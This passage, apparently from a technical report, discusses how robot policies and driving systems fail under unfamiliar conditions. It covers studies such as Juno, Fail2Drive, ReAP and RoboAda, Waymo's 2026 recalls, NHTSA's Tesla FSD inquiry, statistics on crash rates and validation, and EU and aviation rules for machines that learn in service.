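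Training on varied viewpoints largely fixes the camera problem in simulation. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) started from a model trained with one camera position. Its success rate was 91.1% from that position and 16.8% from others. Mixing in images from other positions raised the second figure to 74.7% but lowered the first to 78.7%. Training on pairs of images of the same moment from two viewpoints gave 93.6% from the original position and 79.8% from others. Adding an objective that favours the same action for both images gave 94.2% and 87.2%. Teams can train this way only for changes they expect and can simulate, and a slipped camera is easier to simulate than an unfamiliar kitchen.

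### A changed table and a real arm

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Juno*, tested two models on a real robot arm. The task was to put a red cube into a blue bowl. Both models had learned it from 60 demonstrations on one table, and every test used positions that the demonstrations had not covered. The researchers then added changes one after another, with 20 attempts for each condition:

| Condition | Base model succeeded | Juno succeeded |
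| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar table | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| New tablecloth, cube colour and bowl | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Also a work surface 10 cm higher | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Also a grape in place of the cube | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Juno adds a small network trained to predict how the scene will change when the robot moves, and feeds that network's image features into the VLA. The base model's zero successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to 17%, and Juno's 14 successes are consistent with a rate of 46% to 88%.

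The base model failed when the cloth and the objects' colours changed, whereas background changes did some of the least harm in *LIBERO-Plus*. A model trained on 60 demonstrations at one table may depend more on how that table looks. The base model was also weak to begin with, and Juno's developers ran the comparison on a single task, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere.

### Driving models and unusual obstacles

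Adding unfamiliar obstacles to a route can show whether a driving model has learned to avoid obstacles in general or only familiar ones. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something unusual, such as an animal crossing or hay bales blocking both lanes. The table gives success rates in per cent for four learned models and one set of hand-written rules.

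| Driver | Input | Familiar route | Unusual route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| Hand-written rules | Exact object positions from the simulator | 97.0 | 95.3 |

Success fell by 22.8% on average across the study's seven learned models, relative to the familiar routes. PlanT 2.0 lost 27 points even though it receives every object's true position and so cannot misperceive the scene, which means better perception alone would not fix its driving. The hand-written rules show that a driver with the same information could complete the routes, though those rules had been extended to cover the new situations.

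PlanT 2.0's score for driving around roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. TransFuser++ failed when they removed the sign instead. Both models had apparently learned a shortcut, changing lanes in response to a familiar marker rather than a blocked lane.

A wall across the road cut the scores of all four learned models from about 100 to 0. Most of the walls had a photograph of a road printed on them, and SimLingo steered along the road in the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, even though its laser scanner measures distance, which a photograph does not change. Other unfamiliar obstacles showed up clearly in its laser data, but the network did not mark them as objects.

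Some driving errors occurred even though perception was correct. On a blocked road, TransFuser++ recognised a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. In other cases, a perception error did no harm. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD both predicted the usual orientation for cars parked at odd angles, but sometimes still steered around them.

The models coped best when the right response was to carry on as normal or to brake for something that resembled a pedestrian. They braked more reliably for deer and zebras, which have long legs, than for pigs and crocodiles. The models did worst when they had to do something rare in training, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and that good results there are necessary but not sufficient for driving on real roads.

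### Detecting failures before they happen

A VLA does not give a confidence score for the whole job. The closest substitute is to sample its planned movements several times and measure how much they differ. This works badly if the model has memorised a movement, because it may produce nearly the same reach every time, even towards an empty spot.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared several failure detectors. SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a small classifier that reads the internal features of the vision-language-action (VLA) model. ReAP does not use those features and has two networks of its own. One scores the risk in the current camera image, and the other predicts the scene after the next planned movements and scores its risk. ReAP raises an alarm when either score exceeds its limit. Both networks were trained on recorded successes and failures, with labels that rise steadily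 from 0 at the start of a failed attempt to 1 at its end.

In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector caught and the share of successes that it did not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Alarm time is how far into a failed attempt the first alarm came, with a missed failure counted as 100%.

| Detector | Signal | π0 in simulation: accuracy, alarm time | π0.5 in simulation: accuracy, alarm time | Real arm, three tasks: accuracy |
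| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | Variation between sampled movements | 0.58, 24% | 0.55, 35% | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Diff-DAgger | Error measure from the model's training | 0.53, 16% | 0.56, 31% | not reported |
| SAFE | The model's internal features | 0.87, 38% | 0.67, 61% | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| ReAP | Current and predicted scene | 0.87, 40% | 0.79, 31% | 0.71 to 0.90 |

Detectors based on the policy's own uncertainty gave early alarms mostly because they raised so many. Diff-DAgger's alarm time of 16% on π0 means it missed at most 16% of failures. Given its accuracy of 0.53, it must also have raised an alarm in more than three quarters of successful attempts.

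As with the run-time monitors described earlier, most alarms on a reliable robot would be false. If the robot fails once in ten attempts, a detector that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes raises 18 false alarms for every 8 correct ones.

Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated ReAP on recordings of the same policies doing the same tasks. Its accuracy might be lower on a new site, since limits fitted to successes in one place may not suit another. On the real arm, the software recorded alarms without stopping the robot, so the test does not show how many failures a warning would have prevented. Checking the current image took only about 10 ms, and predicting the next scene added only about 14 ms to each decision, whereas STAC's repeated sampling more than tripled the time per decision.

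An alarm helps only if the robot can respond safely. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work that remains before a shared model can run on a particular robot. None fell into the category for safe stopping and recovery. They stress that this does not mean the problem is solved, and conclude that recovery is not yet a central research goal for such models.

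### Adapting a whole policy

Some changes affect how a robot moves without making its camera images wrong, such as a worn joint or a full mug that looks empty. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboAda* that the planned movement is usually still right in these cases, but the commands no longer produce it. Their method corrects the commands and leaves the policy unchanged.

After each group of movements, RoboAda uses a model of the undamaged robot to work out which command would normally have produced the observed motion. If the policy commanded 4 cm and the arm moved 2 cm, that command is 2 cm. For each direction of movement, the software then weighs three explanations: the robot is unchanged, it scales or shifts every command by a fixed amount, or its response depends on its state, as when it has just picked up a load. It gives more weight to explanations that predict the next result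 well.

The next command minimises the expected error under these weights. Suppose the plan calls for 4 cm, and the software gives equal weight to an unchanged robot and to one that moves half as far as commanded. Ignoring the uncertainty within each explanation, the command x minimises

0.5 × (x − 4)² + 0.5 × (0.5x − 4)²

which gives 4.8 cm. Once the evidence clearly favours the weaker robot, the command rises to 8 cm. In the tests, the estimate of how far the arm moves per command reached the true value within four to six groups of movements.

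Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation, with changes such as weakened joints, delayed commands and hidden loads. The table gives the percentage success rates of one policy, Cosmos Policy, with three of the seven earlier adaptation methods.

| Method | Hidden physical changes | Nothing changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen policy | 33.0 | 95.0 |
| TTT layer | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| ALRA | 46.8 | 95.0 |
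| GrBAL | 52.3 | 81.3 |
| RoboAda | 69.6 | 95.0 |

The seven earlier methods reached success rates between 30.2% and 52.3%. One of them, the TTT layer, halved success when nothing had changed. Zhang and colleagues explain that such methods keep updating without estimating how reliable each update is, so they respond to random variation in the robot's motion. RoboAda also raised average success across five policies from 27.8% to 62.9%. The team reimplemented the earlier methods itself and ran all the tests in simulation.

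RoboAda does not correct perception errors. On the altered scenes of *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-PRO*, with no physical change added, its performance stayed within 3.2 points of the frozen policy's. A weak joint is detectable because the arm stops short of where it was sent, but an arm that reaches accurately for the wrong object produces no such error.

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, adapt the control policies of walking robots to added weight and to rocky or slippery ground. Training such a policy also produces a critic, a second network that predicts how well an action will turn out. Engineers usually discard the critic, but this method keeps it on the robot and adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. An extra term discourages the policy from following overconfident ratings. The method improved the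 performance of a real four-legged Unitree Go2 with 2 or 3 kg strapped to one calf. But the critic learned under the same conditions as the policy, so its ratings also become less reliable as conditions change.

Zhu and colleagues offer a comparable method for visual changes. The robot first makes 40 attempts under the new conditions. Juno's prediction network then trains on all of them, because even a failed movement shows how the scene responded. The policy trains only on attempts that verifiably succeeded, and the researchers then freeze both networks. On the real arm, success rose from 11 of 20 attempts to 14 under changing light, and from 8 to 13 with noise added to the camera images.

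Differences of three and five successes in 20 attempts could be due to chance. The method also needs a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded, and it learns from failures, so the robot has to fail first. At the frozen model's success rates, the 40 attempts would include about 18 failures under changing light, or 24 with camera noise. Those failures are acceptable when a robot is handling a cube and a bowl, but not when it is learning to recognise the edge of a ditch.

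## The record of robots in service

Commercial robots cover far more ground than any field trial, so their records include failures too rare for a trial to reveal. The best public records are for robotaxis, because US operators must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. City streets are more orderly than a quarry, but floods can hide lane markings and road works can contradict them. Both problems led Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to issue recalls in 2026. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls usually involve new software or operating limits without a garage visit.

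### Water that the car detected

On 4 April 2026, crews had to pull an empty Waymo car out of high water in San Antonio. On 20 April, during heavy rain, another empty car drove onto a flooded road in the city, and the current carried it into Salado Creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

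Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes a car that identified potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, then drove on at reduced speed. According to the report, the defect is that on faster roads, Waymo's cars may slow for a flooded lane without stopping. A segmentation test would have counted the water pixels as correctly labeled.

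That suggests a planning problem, though the word "potentially" means a perception problem is also possible. A shallow puddle and a deep flood can look the same on the surface, so the software has to weigh the chance of deep water against the danger of stopping on a fast road. If driving into deep water is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds about 5%. Engineers could get this wrong by misjudging the relative harms or by relying on a probability estimate that is too low. Waymo left the cause field in the report blank.

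On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to steer all 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads when and where flood risk was raised, but it did not change how the cars handle water. NHTSA (2026) noted in its reply that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the April limits did not keep every car out of the water.

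### Construction zones

The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles and began in Phoenix. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway road works. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a perception failure.

The events of 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area are harder to classify. Seven cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. The two could combine, because a planner that receives only a weak signal of road works may reasonably rank another hazard above them.

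In the first version of its report, filed on 17 June, Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements and new operating procedures. According to the 2 July version, the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned road works and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that enters a zone. Slowing down reduces the harm from a mistake even if recognition does not improve. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June.

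The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News, the department complained that the new incidents followed the corrective actions taken after May.

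Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country. It filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

A separate recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the 8 May crash that led to it. The software correctly read an officer's signal to stop, and the car stopped. After cross-traffic hid the officer from view, the software did not keep following the signal, and the car moved into the intersection and hit a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction.

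| Problem | What went wrong | Stage this suggests | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flooded roads | Cars detected water, slowed and drove on | Planning | Limits by weather and map |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Cars did not recognise signs | Perception | Operating changes, then software |
| Bay Area closed lanes, May | Wrong priorities, missed construction zone, or both | Planning, perception or both | Software, planned-works data, remote help |
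| Officers directing traffic | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | Memory of the scene | Software |
| Stopped school buses | Software gave priority to not blocking other vehicles | Planning | Software |

None of these descriptions mentions a wrong prediction of what other road users would do. Several are closer to the failures in the *Fail2Drive* simulations, where a driving system that received the exact position of every object still failed in unusual scenes.

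The school-bus recall of December 2025 also raises doubts about software fixes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and a software update that reached all affected vehicles by 17 November. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had reported the update complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

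### Tesla's warning system

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covers both the driving of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and the software that monitors its cameras. FSD steers and brakes using cameras, while a driver must stay ready to take over. Tesla's "degradation detection" software is a run-time monitor that is meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, citing four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis of whether the software detects reduced visibility and alerts the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

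Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA found Tesla's FSD software failed to warn drivers when conditions such as sun glare and fog blinded the cameras. Teslarati quotes the agency's finding that in each of the crashes it described, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the same glare disables both the driving software and its monitor, the driver gets no warning when one is most needed.

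An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA seeks a recall or closes the case. On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The 24-part request covers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The title matters because Tesla removed radar from its cars. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) allowed more time for some of them. In October, Digital Trends still described the analysis as under way.

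### Crash rates per mile

These failures are rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo claimed in September 2026 that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than statistically comparable human drivers, as Rivers notes. The *Los Angeles Times* analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The number of Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road.

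A reduction such as 95% can rest on very few crashes. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had one, the reduction is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 99.9%. Even the low end would be a large improvement. The comparison also depends on matching the roads and weather. If a company takes its cars off the road during floods, the human figure should also exclude driving in floods.

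Crash rates leave out most of the failures described above. They don't include the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, because none involved a collision. WPXI quotes Waymo as saying it provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, 11 incidents in 40 days come to about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, because most robotaxi trips presumably stay on city streets. There is no human rate to compare it with, because crash databases don't record drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without a collision.

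Tesla's figures have drawn sharper criticism. In a letter to NHTSA, lawmakers asked whether the agency had independently checked Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving, and whether it had requested the underlying data, crash definitions and mileage (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also asked about Tesla's five-second disengagement window, which could leave a crash out of FSD's record if, for example, a driver took over from FSD in fog eight seconds before impact.

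### Farms, pavements, mines and warehouses

Robots off the road have no public record of this kind. NHTSA's crash reporting covers vehicles on public roads, so it does not include a cart in a vineyard or a truck in a mine. Most of what is known about such machines comes from their makers. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) draws on eight years of deployments by the farm-robot company Burro to describe conditions that simulation had not predicted, such as sensor interference and changing greenhouse environments. An account like this is useful for learning what goes wrong, but a buyer would also need the number of failures and the distance driven to calculate a failure rate.

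Companies that run delivery robots on pavements publicise how many deliveries the robots have made, and suppliers of driverless mine trucks publicise how much material the trucks have moved. These figures show that the machines do useful work, but they do not include interventions or near misses.

US employers must report workplace deaths and serious injuries to the government, and mines report to a separate agency. These records do not include the hours that robots worked, so a low count may mean that the robots are safe or that few are in use. An employer's yearly injury total for a warehouse also mixes robot accidents with falls and strained backs.

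The best available figures for robots on rough ground still come from field trials, such as ROAM's two major interventions in 10.1 km. These figures cover a tiny distance compared with Waymo's, but the researchers published the route and explained what caused each intervention.

### How a fleet retrains

Fleet operators usually train one network centrally and copy it to every machine. The machines record sensor data, and software or staff pick out useful moments, such as hard braking or a call for remote help. People label these moments, often with help from software. Engineers train a new version, test it in simulation and on recordings kept out of training, and try it with safety drivers. They usually release it to a few vehicles before the rest, and the network stays fixed between releases.

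Waymo does not say whether its remedies involved retraining networks or rewriting rules, but the dates show how long the whole cycle takes. The table compares these dates with those of two projects from the field trials.

| Change | Time until it was in use |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo, limits on flooded roads | Same day as the accident |
| Waymo, construction-zone software | 42 days after the Bay Area events |
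| Waymo, school-bus software | 53 days after the first listed citation |
| Waymo, hand-signal software | 182 days after the crash |
| US Army research team, images labelled overnight | At least a day and a half after collection |
| Wild Visual Navigation, learning while walking | Less than 5 minutes |

On-site learning is thousands of times faster, partly because it skips most of the work, including testing the new weights before the robot uses them.

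The argument for central training is strongest for rare events. At one closed-lane incident per 260,000 trips, a single Waymo car, which makes about 130 trips a week, would have one about every 38 years, while the fleet had almost two a week. A driverless car should not learn about road crews by driving among them, and a car that learned only from its own experience would almost certainly never have a closed-lane incident to learn from.

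Validation takes time for the same reason. If a fleet completes n trips without an incident, engineers can be 95% confident that the true incident rate is below about 3/n. To show that a fix for closed lanes has brought the rate below one in 260,000, Waymo would need about 780,000 trips without an incident, or 11 days of service. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 7.8 million trips, or about 16 weeks. Simulation can shorten this, as long as the simulated closures resemble real ones.

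The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. Freeway service resumed in late June, and the incidents listed in the November recall start on 1 October. If none happened in between, the fleet made about 7 million trips without an incident, and a team could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Robots that share a network also share its faults. In both 2026 reports, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. A correction reaches all of them, and so would a bad update. If each robot learns on site, a mistake stays in one robot, but an operator with 500 robots has 500 different networks to test, and the test results are out of date as soon as the robots learn again.

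The argument for on-site learning is stronger on a farm or in a quarry. A company with three machines can't make the millions of trips needed to collect rare events, a remote site may have no connection for uploading images, and local soil may differ from anything in the central data. A robot can also gather reliable labels for the ground at low risk, except in places such as deep water. Developers could sensibly train recognition of people, water and drop-offs centrally, test it before release, and let a small part of the model adapt to local terrain. Wild Visual Navigation already works in nearly this way, since its large network stays frozen.

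### Rules for machines that learn in service

The European Union has the most explicit rules. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that has no provisions on machine learning. The new regulation covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a machine-learning system of this kind performs a safety function, such as stopping for a person, an independent body must assess it.

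The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while it learns. For software that performs safety functions, the maker must enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

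The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that was trained in a factory and then stays fixed. For on-site learning, much depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. It arguably does not if the robot learns which grass is easiest to cross while a separate, fixed system stops it for people and ditches, but it does if the learned map is the only thing keeping the robot out of a pond.

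Aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. It covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them, so a delivery drone that updated its own obstacle detector in flight would have no route to approval under it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

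Safety standards mostly reflect a similar view. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, advises against software that reconfigures itself while running, at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. ISO 21448 (2022) covers road vehicles that cause harm although nothing has broken, as when a car detects a flood and drives on. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including monitoring after release. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

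The US does not generally require approval before a new version of driving software goes into use. Regulators act afterwards, as NHTSA did when it investigated the school-bus update and California did with its freeway ban. The recall process suits a fleet with one shared network, because a company can describe one defect and one remedy. It would be harder to apply to robots that had each learned something different.

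### What incident records leave out

An incident record can prove that a failure is possible. The incident on 20 April showed that Waymo's cars did not always stop for deep water, however good their average was. A few incidents can also reveal a pattern, such as repeated trouble with cones and closed lanes.

The cause is much harder to establish. Waymo left the cause field blank in both 2026 reports, and its "and/or" suggests that even engineers with all the data could not always tell poor recognition from poor priorities. If a network failed to recognise a construction zone, the report does not show whether the spacing of the cones, the light or something else caused the failure. Finding out would take controlled tests like those in *Fail2Drive*.

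Sometimes it isn't clear which system was driving. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed this, though the car's data logs could show whether FSD was engaged.

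Tesla receives no data from a crash that destroys the car's communication system, so its figures may undercount some of the most serious crashes, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

Failures without a crash are recorded only if somebody notices them. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about one car. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane on an empty road at night has no witnesses. Its logs may not help, because software that fails to recognise a construction zone would not normally record entering one. An operator could find the event later by comparing the car's route with a list of planned closures, but a farm or a quarry seldom has such a list. A robot that passes close to a ditch it never detected will probably leave no record of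 a near miss.
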